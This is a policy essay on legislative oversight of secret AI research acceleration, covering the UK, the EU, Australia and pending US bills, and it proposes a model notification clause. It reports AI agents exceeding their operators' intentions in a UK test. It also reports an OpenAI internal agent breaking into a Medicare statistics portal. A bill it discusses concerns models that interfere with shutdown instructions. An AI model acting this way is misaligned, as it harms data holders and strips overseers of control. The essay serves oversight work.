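The passages he read out gave no speed-up figure and named no company. In the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence and asked what the companies were saying in private. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. MPs learned that the conversations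 had taken place and, in general terms, what was said, but not what the companies had told him about their own research.

Burnham also had a political reason to publish the letter. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he was using the hearing to launch four principles for AI, including transparency and independent checks on developers. A prime minister who wanted to keep such a letter private probably could have, because Britain has no law on overseeing the most advanced AI.

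The institute does publish less convenient findings. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's written statement to Parliament on September 7, cited the institute's May results on hacking. The length of task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or roughly fivefold a year, and the newest models were well above that trend. The minister also told Parliament that AI agents had exceeded their operators' intentions in one of the institute's own tests. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results.

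Outsiders cannot tell how much the UK's AI Security Institute withholds. It has good reasons to withhold its test questions and any instructions for attacks that still work. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 also lets departments refuse requests for information that companies gave them in confidence or that the intelligence agencies supplied.

### Access that Washington can interrupt

The institute can test models, and so publish results, only when companies agree. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four days earlier, the US export controls had barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States (The National, 2026). This seems to include the institute's British staff, though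 it is not clear whether they lost access.

The interference was more direct in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. Two days before the news broke, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

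An American official gave the reason as "because they're American companies", and said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Securing those systems could justify a short delay. But Britain could not contest the decision or find out for itself what it was missing, and the companies had little reason to defy the White House on Britain's behalf.

By October 11 the administration had decided to let American developers give the institute early access again, according to a Telegraph report relayed in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed this. If the report is right, Britain both lost and regained access through decisions made in Washington.

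### What Parliament can see

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament has the best access to secrets of any UK committee, but it does not list the institute among the bodies it oversees, which include MI5, MI6, GCHQ and the National Cyber Force. The committee could ask GCHQ what it had learned about AI acceleration, but has no clear right to ask the institute the same question.

The committee is also less independent than its American counterparts. The prime minister nominates its members after some consultation with the leader of the opposition, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, he can also have material removed from its reports if he considers that publishing it would hamper the agencies' work. In December 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) complained of the "long-standing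 inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit, but welcomed the first signs of improvement. When asked whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses, the minister Jarvis (2026) replied in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that the 2013 Act was designed to give it the access it needed.

The Act also lets ministers withhold "sensitive information" from the committee on national security grounds, including information from a foreign government that does not consent to its disclosure. For example, if the NSA told GCHQ that an American AI company had tripled the pace of its research, and the US government objected to sharing this, a British minister could refuse to tell even the committee's nine parliamentarians, who are trusted with the country's intelligence secrets.

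Ordinary Commons committees work mostly in public. They can ask for documents and hear evidence in private, but civil servants appear on behalf of their ministers, who in practice decide what confidential material to hand over. Even arranging a meeting can take time. On September 7 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete that its July request to meet the institute had not been confirmed until that week.

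Another MP, Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, wrote to Narayan at about the same time. In her letter of September 4, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what duties companies had to report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Narayan's statement three days later described the incidents but mentioned no such duty. Close ties between AI companies and the executive are evidently a concern in Britain too. Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was joining Anthropic in a lobbying role while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, some of it on AI. She asked how the government would stop him passing on commercially valuable information.

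The business committee, by then renamed, got further by holding a public hearing on October 13. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards questioned the institute and senior officials. The hearing at least allowed the committee, which had no secret briefings, to compare three accounts in an afternoon.

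In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. The criticism is more striking because seven of the committee's 11 members belonged to the governing Labour Party. The report lists ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models, weak controls on internal deployment before release, and poor protection for whistleblowers. None of the ten is about Parliament's own access. If they were closed, the British executive would learn much more about AI acceleration, but MPs would still depend on ministers to pass it on.

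### The European Union

The European Union has gone further than Britain by imposing legal duties on AI companies. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply models or systems in the EU. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code must give the European Commission, the EU's executive, a report on each covered model.

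*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes two provisions that come close to requiring companies to report acceleration. A company must describe how it has used the model and how it expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

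A Commission official reading such a report would learn that AI was helping to build AI. However, the two provisions do not require companies to state how much AI speeds up the work, and the plans for the next six months need only be high-level. Timing is a bigger weakness, because Kwon and Casper note that companies owe the detailed report when they place a model on the market. For internal systems, the main document is a general safety framework, which describes a company's procedures and may reveal little about any particular model. Companies also judge for themselves whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

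Unlike California's law, the AI Act does not expressly cover internal deployment, so whether it applies is uncertain. The argument that it does starts with the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo adds that Commission guidelines give a model's use for "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market.

The opposing argument relies on two exceptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A company could argue that the first exception covers a model that only does AI research, and that the second covers its unfinished successor.

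Pistillo thinks the provisions are consistent, with internal deployment able to bring a system under the Act unless scientific research is its only purpose, and work on the system before that deployment arguably exempt. Kwon and Casper also regard the research exception as narrow, but they worry more that nobody has drawn a clear line between exempt research and everyday operational use. The two analyses differ mainly on how much protection an uncertain rule provides. A company that wanted to avoid reporting would benefit from the uncertainty until the Commission or a court resolved it.

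If a company lets staff in Dublin use a new model for legal work and programming as well as research, the sole-purpose exception should not apply, and the use is plainly in the Union. Both points are in doubt if the company keeps another model in California, uses it only to design better models and never sells it, yet this second model is more likely to produce a secret acceleration. Lawyers could still argue that the Act applies to it because the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, but it is unclear whether a successor model would count as output.

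Even a full report to the Commission would not automatically reach the European Parliament. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains, and it does not name Parliament as a recipient. Members can question the Commission and set up committees of inquiry. A 2010 agreement between the two institutions also lets the Commission share confidential documents with selected members under agreed conditions, but members have to know enough to ask for them.

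A secret shared between an AI company and the European Commission would still be less dangerous than one shared with the US executive. The Commission can fine companies and restrict products, but it has no army, police force or foreign spy service that could exploit a better model. Excluding Parliament would mainly lead to worse laws and weaker scrutiny of the Commission's decisions.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

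Australia was late to learn of a 2026 breach by an OpenAI agent, according to emails and text messages reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On June 19, an internal agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

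| Who learned of the breach | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | By August 12 | 54 |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare, by email | September 10 | 83 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials | September 19 | 92 |
| The public | September 23 | 96 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of old agent runs, and then waited another four weeks to report it. It emailed its report to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

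Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed in a speech at the United Nations that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, and he told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). At the time, the government believed the agent had not accessed any personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

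Australia's Parliament obtained the details two months later. Senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence, and on November 23 the government tabled almost 100 pages of it. The American government, by contrast, had withheld all 30 records it listed about its framework for testing models. The Australian papers came too late to affect the response to the breach, but legislators could use them when preparing the AI safety law that the government plans for 2027.

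Australia would find it harder to learn about AI acceleration than about the breach. The breach happened on an Australian server, so investigators had something to examine and OpenAI had an obvious victim to notify. A California company that doubles the pace of its research leaves no evidence in Australia and has no duty to tell anyone there. Australian legislators would probably hear of it only if the company published the figure, or if the US government knew and chose to tell the Australian government, whose ministers then told Parliament.

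## How a notification law could be written

None of the main AI bills before Congress in 2026 would reliably inform legislators if a company told only the NSA about AI acceleration. Some come close enough for a drafter to borrow their wording. Bills not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so their sponsors will have a chance to improve them.

### What the current texts would cover

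The closest existing proposal is the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on June 25, 2026. It would require developers to tell the Commerce Secretary about certain dangerous capabilities and incidents within seven days. A developer would have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to think this could seriously affect national security or public safety.

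The words "when unprompted" would probably exclude most real cases, because models usually speed up research by doing what staff tell them. The duty also applies only to models that the Secretary has designated, and the rules for designating them could take 180 days to write. If a dozen models together doubled the pace of a company's research, the company might argue that no single model had materially accelerated it.

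The Secretary would pass reports to ten people in Congress, the four party leaders and six committee chairs. If one party controlled both chambers, it would supply eight of the ten, whereas the Gang of Eight is normally split evenly. Senator Warner, as vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, would not have been on the list. The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform the ten of an imminent or ongoing risk. The bill also sets a 30-day deadline, apparently meant for all other reports, but its cross-reference covers only supplementary ones. Under a literal reading, Congress might never hear of an initial report that involved no imminent or ongoing risk.

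Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader plan on June 4, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would make large developers publish risk assessments and hire licensed auditors, who would report to CAISI. On July 23 they introduced the Frontier Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

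The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could reasonably leave out a threefold speed-up because it is not an incident. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which may include the NSA's own use of a model.

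Congress would receive much less than the Commerce Department. From 2028 it would get a yearly report containing only anonymised, combined information about safety incidents. State attorneys general could sign up for the quarterly summaries, so a state attorney general might know more about a company's internal models than the Senate Intelligence Committee. If a developer supplied a model only under national security confidentiality agreements, it could postpone its public report on that model indefinitely, as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department.

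Another weakness of the Frontier Act is that it covers only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Faster research tends to produce better training methods, which let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power, so some of the most important results of an acceleration could fall below the threshold.

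Congress would learn more from the bill's rules on emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to send the order and the reasons for it to four committees within three days. Nobody else in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. Officials could not enforce a secret restriction of the kind VandeHei described if they based it on such a risk.

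Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the Frontier Act. Companies would have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about incidents such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction. Congress would get a report only after the department issued an emergency order. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI they offer to others, so a company that sold nothing would be exempt.

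Two sections of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would provide information directly to the intelligence committees. Section 705 requires a classified report every 180 days on new uses of AI that any intelligence agency is considering for the following year. The NSA would probably have to report that it was considering using a company's undisclosed model, but not that it had heard the company's research had sped up. Section 709 requires a risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses exports of American model weights, advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment. A company that keeps its best model in the United States needs no export licence, so section 709 would not require an assessment of that model.

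The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. The bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and require complete cost figures for each programme, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Those figures might reveal spending on an undisclosed model, but the article describes no provision about the pace of companies' research.

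California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), already in force, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, on much the same schedule as the Frontier Act would. From January 2027 the office must send the state legislature a yearly report, but the report will contain only anonymised, combined information about safety incidents. The Frontier Act would stop states from enforcing such rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois among the laws the Act targets.

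| Text | What legislators would receive | Would it cover acceleration told only to the NSA? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Notice to ten leaders and chairs | Only if the model acted "unprompted" | Sent to a House committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | Risk reports that companies publish | Probably not | Discussion draft of June 4 |
| Frontier Act | Yearly incident reports; emergency orders | No | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
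| AI Kill Switch Act | A report after an emergency order | No | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| S. 4615, section 705 | Classified reports on planned uses of AI | Only if an agency considered using the model | On the Senate calendar in August |
| S. 4615, section 709 | Risk assessments before AI exports | No | On the Senate calendar in August |
| House intelligence bill | Fuller budget figures | Probably not | Approved by committee in July |
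| SB 53 | Yearly incident reports, in California only | No | In force |

According to a September 17 headline in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The two sections of S. 4615 may be more likely to pass than the stand-alone bills, because Congress passed the last two intelligence authorisation acts as part of its yearly defence bill.

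### Who must report, and what triggers a report

A law could require the company, the agency or both to notify the legislature. The company has the figures, and its duty would apply even if it had told nobody in government, but it may not want legislators to know. A duty on the agency would follow existing intelligence laws, but it would not cover anything the agency had never heard, and officials could decide that what they had heard was insignificant. If both had to report separately, committees could compare the two accounts, and neither the company nor the agency could safely omit a conversation that the other might mention.

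A measured speed-up is the most direct trigger for a report, but it is easy to dispute. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If a law required a report at 2, a company in that position could cite the main estimate and not report. A safer law would require a report once the top of the plausible range reached 2. This would cause some false alarms, but each would lead to little more than an unnecessary confidential report. The law would also need to set the baseline and a schedule for measuring, or companies could choose a baseline that made the speed-up look smaller, or not measure at all.

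A law could also require notification when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to replace all of a company's researchers. This trigger needs no baseline, but it might come very late, since research could become several times faster before a model could replace every researcher. The thresholds in companies' safety policies differ, and a company can rewrite its policy.

The third possibility is to require a report whenever a company briefs a security agency. A briefing has a definite date, and nobody has to agree on how to measure progress. This trigger also directly targets executive-only disclosure. However, a company could avoid it by telling nobody or by talking to an official outside the listed agencies. It would also produce far too many reports if it covered every conversation between agencies and AI companies.

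The law would work better if either a measured speed-up or a briefing to a national security agency triggered notification than if only one of them did. The speed-up trigger would cover a company that had told nobody, and the briefing trigger would cover one that had avoided measuring its speed-up.

### Who receives it, and how soon

Telling only eight congressional leaders reduces the risk of leaks, but it also limits what they can do with the information. The full intelligence committees have staff with clearances, and the commerce committees could write a law regulating the industry. A joint committee could combine these strengths, but Congress would have to create it first. A notification law could name the existing committees and let a joint committee replace them later.

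Telling all members would make the secret hard to keep, especially if they received the full report. As a compromise, the law could require the committees to tell every member that a report exists. Otherwise members may not know to ask for it, as happened in the House with the telephone records in 2011.

The bills' deadlines range from 24 hours, for a safety incident under the Frontier Act that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to 180 days between reports under section 705. Moran's bill gives the company seven days and the Secretary 30, for a total of 37. If research were running at three times its old pace, 37 days would bring as much progress as 111 days had before, and 180 days about as much as 18 months.

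A deadline of a day or two would be too short, because first estimates are often wrong. Moran's bill handles this well by letting companies send what they know and add to it later. Reporting directly to Congress would save more time than shortening the company's deadline, because it would remove the 30 days the report spends at an agency.

### Contents, public summary and checks

A useful report would give the speed-up as a range, state the baseline and the measure of capability, and estimate how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It would also describe the company's best internal model and say when staff began using it. Committees don't need a description of the research methods.

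The agency's report should cover what officials asked for and what they offered, including contracts, clearances or faster approval. This would make a security patronage bargain harder to hide. For planned uses, Section 705 would also require agencies to describe the risks they have found, the tests they have done and those they still need to do.

A law could leave out the public summary, as Moran's bill does by exempting the reports from freedom-of-information requests. It could instead require only a public announcement that a report exists, or require the speed-up to be published as a rough range. The Frontier Act has a sensible rule for redactions in published reports. A developer must say what kind of information it has removed and why, keep the original for at least five years, and send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department. A notification law could require that copy to go to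 Congress too.

A notification law also needs a way to check the figures. Under the Frontier Act, the largest developers would hire licensed outside assessors, who could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. The assessors would have to disclose any serious limits on their access, so a committee would at least know what the assessors had not seen. But companies would choose and pay them, and the Commerce Department would license them. Congress would be more independent if its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could inspect the same records, but the bill only asks GAO to study the market for assessors.

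### Penalties and expiry

Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day under the Frontier Act's reporting rules and $2 million a day under Moran's bill. Even the higher fine would be about 7% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and the company might pay it for a few months to protect a valuable secret. Personal liability could be more effective. It is already a federal crime to lie in a document that the law requires someone to submit to Congress, so an executive who signed a false report would risk prosecution.

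Fining an agency makes little sense, since one part of the government would be paying another. Congress could instead bar an agency from spending money on the company's unreleased models if it had failed to report. This would take away the benefit officials were most likely to want from keeping the secret.

An expiry date would force Congress to revise the law as the technology changed. Section 705 would expire on October 1, 2032, which is a long way off given how fast AI develops. But a law with a short term is easier for opponents to end, because they only have to block its renewal. A five-year term, with a public review after two years, would be a reasonable compromise.

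### A model clause

The clause below puts these choices together in plain words. A real bill would need definitions and more detail.

1. **Measurement.** Every three months, a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years estimates how fast its best models are improving, compared with the industry's average pace in 2024 and 2025. It includes unreleased models and uses a public method that NIST sets.
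2. **The company's report.** The company reports to Congress within seven days if the top of its estimated range reaches 2, and again if it reaches 4, 8 and so on. It also reports within seven days of telling any federal official that its AI research is speeding up, or giving an official figures that show this. Later briefings on the same speed-up go in a monthly list.
3. **The agency's report.** An agency that receives such information reports on the same schedule what it learned, asked for and offered.
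4. **Recipients.** Reports go to the four party leaders and to all members of the intelligence and commerce committees, with their cleared staff. Within ten days, the committees tell every other member that a report exists.
5. **Contents.** The company gives its estimate and range, AI's contribution to the speed-up, the computing power it uses for research, and the test scores of its best internal model. It may leave out research methods.
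6. **Public notice.** Thirty days after its first report, the company publishes the speed-up as a range. The president may delay this once, by up to 90 days, after giving the committees written reasons.
7. **Checks.** GAO may inspect the company's records and interview its staff.
8. **Secrecy.** No contract or classification decision prevents a company or its staff from giving the committees the company's own figures.
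9. **Penalties.** A company that reports late pays up to $5 million a day. An agency that reports late may not use or pay for that company's unreleased models until it has reported.
10. **Expiry.** The clause lapses after five years unless Congress renews it.

NIST rather than GAO sets the method because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive duties to the head of GAO, whom Congress can remove. An administration could weaken the clause by choosing a poor method, but the method would be public, so GAO and outside researchers could criticise it.

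### The clause applied to a secret briefing

Suppose a company measures a threefold speed-up on March 1, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 3.8, and briefs the NSA on March 10.

| Date | What happens under the clause |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The company measures the speed-up |
| March 8 | Its report to Congress is due |
| March 10 | It briefs the NSA |
| March 17 | The NSA's report is due, as is the company's report of the briefing |
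| March 18 | The deadline for the committees to tell all members that a report exists |
| April 7 | The company publishes the range |
| July 6 | The latest date for publication if the president delays it |

Congress learns of the speed-up two days before the NSA does. If the company thinks the agency needs to know first, it can brief the NSA during the first week. By March 17 the committees can compare the company's account with the NSA's and call both to a closed hearing. In the 16 days since March 1, the company has made as much progress as it used to make in 48 days.

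The pending bills would produce different results. Moran's bill would require the company to report to the Commerce Department by March 8, but only if its model had acted unprompted. Congress might then hear by April 7. Under the Frontier Act, the Commerce Department might learn something about the speed-up from the next quarterly summary, but Congress would not. The Kill Switch Act would not apply because there was no incident.

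Section 705 would help only if an intelligence agency was considering using the model. If the last report had gone out on March 9, the next would be due on September 5. By then, 188 days after the measurement, the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in about 18 months.

### Where the clause could fail

A company might try to avoid the clause by not measuring its progress, but it would then miss a quarterly deadline that committees could check. It could not avoid the clause by telling CAISI or a White House adviser instead of the NSA, since the clause covers every federal official. A private conversation at a conference would be harder to detect. If both sides kept quiet about it, only the quarterly estimate or a whistleblower would reveal the speed-up. A company could also split into smaller firms to stay below the spending threshold, so a real bill should copy the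 Frontier Act's rule for counting affiliates together.

The threshold would still be open to argument. METR's estimates depended heavily on its assumptions about task difficulty, so a company could choose assumptions that kept its range below 2. NIST's method would have to specify which assumptions to test and account for new kinds of models that older tests measure badly. A company that failed to recognize it had crossed the threshold because of an honest error should have to correct its report but not pay a fine.

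Congress could be overloaded with reports. If eight companies each briefed an agency once a week, and both sides had to report every briefing, Congress would receive 832 reports a year. The monthly lists would cut this to at most 192, not counting the first reports, and most would be short. Committees might still stop reading them, so each list should begin with what has changed since the last one.

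Even a few reports could be useless to a committee with weak technical staff. The committee might confuse a 12-fold increase in researchers' productivity with a 12-fold increase in the pace of AI progress. A standard form and GAO access to the records would help, but Congress would also have to pay for experts, because otherwise only the company that sent the report could explain it.

No wording can force a determined president to cooperate. He could order the NSA not to report, citing his authority over classified information, or sue to stop the company from giving information to Congress, as the Ford administration did with AT&T. The company's duty to report makes refusal less effective, because the company would send Congress its own figures separately. A court might still protect what the NSA told the company. The ban on using unreleased models would put pressure on the agency, but officials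 could secretly ignore it, and a committee would need evidence before it could act.

The clause might also discourage companies from telling agencies anything. Its measurement rule reduces this risk, since a company that told agencies nothing would still have to report a speed-up to Congress. But companies could still share less about other matters. A real bill should say that a warning about a software flaw or a stolen model does not count as a briefing on acceleration, so that companies don't delay urgent warnings to consult lawyers.

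To reassure companies, Moran's bill bars governments from using the reports to regulate or penalise them, except when responding to risks to security or public safety. That goes too far for a law about acceleration, because legislators might want to regulate AI research in response to the reports. Protecting companies from penalties based on an honest report would be enough, and would leave Congress free to change the law.

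### When nobody reports

If the company and the agency both stay silent, Congress depends on someone inside to tell it. A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the rules are for AI researchers who talk to outsiders. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

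The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

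Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI could be right that they broke its rules, and companies need to stop staff from exposing valuable methods. Either way, a researcher at another company who noticed a secret speed-up might now hesitate to mention it to an evaluator.

SB 53 would help such a researcher only in some cases. It protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority. A speed-up might not count as such a danger, and the protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. The Frontier Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a safety incident to the Commerce Department, but it does not protect an employee from being fired for doing so.

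Staff at intelligence agencies have a separate channel for taking certain serious complaints to the intelligence committees, but before contacting the committees directly they must ask their agency's leadership, through an inspector general, how to do so securely. Section 306 of S. 4615 would let them contact the committees if they received no instructions within seven days, though the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes the section as setting a deadline for inspectors general to reply. The House intelligence bill would give law-enforcement powers to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community. Federal News Network quotes the current inspector general, Christopher Fox, arguing that such powers could have protected whistleblowers "in earlier eras of intelligence abuse".

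A notification law would make both channels more useful by giving employees something definite to report. An NSA analyst could complain that the agency had broken the law by not telling Congress about a briefing. A company researcher would only have to show good reason to believe that a required report was missing or false, which is much easier than proving that faster research is dangerous.

The law should specify whom company staff may tell, such as the committees' cleared staff and GAO, and protect only disclosures of facts the report should have contained. If the company fires an employee after such a disclosure, it should have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. That case might take a year, so GAO should be able to inspect the company's records as soon as it receives a credible complaint.
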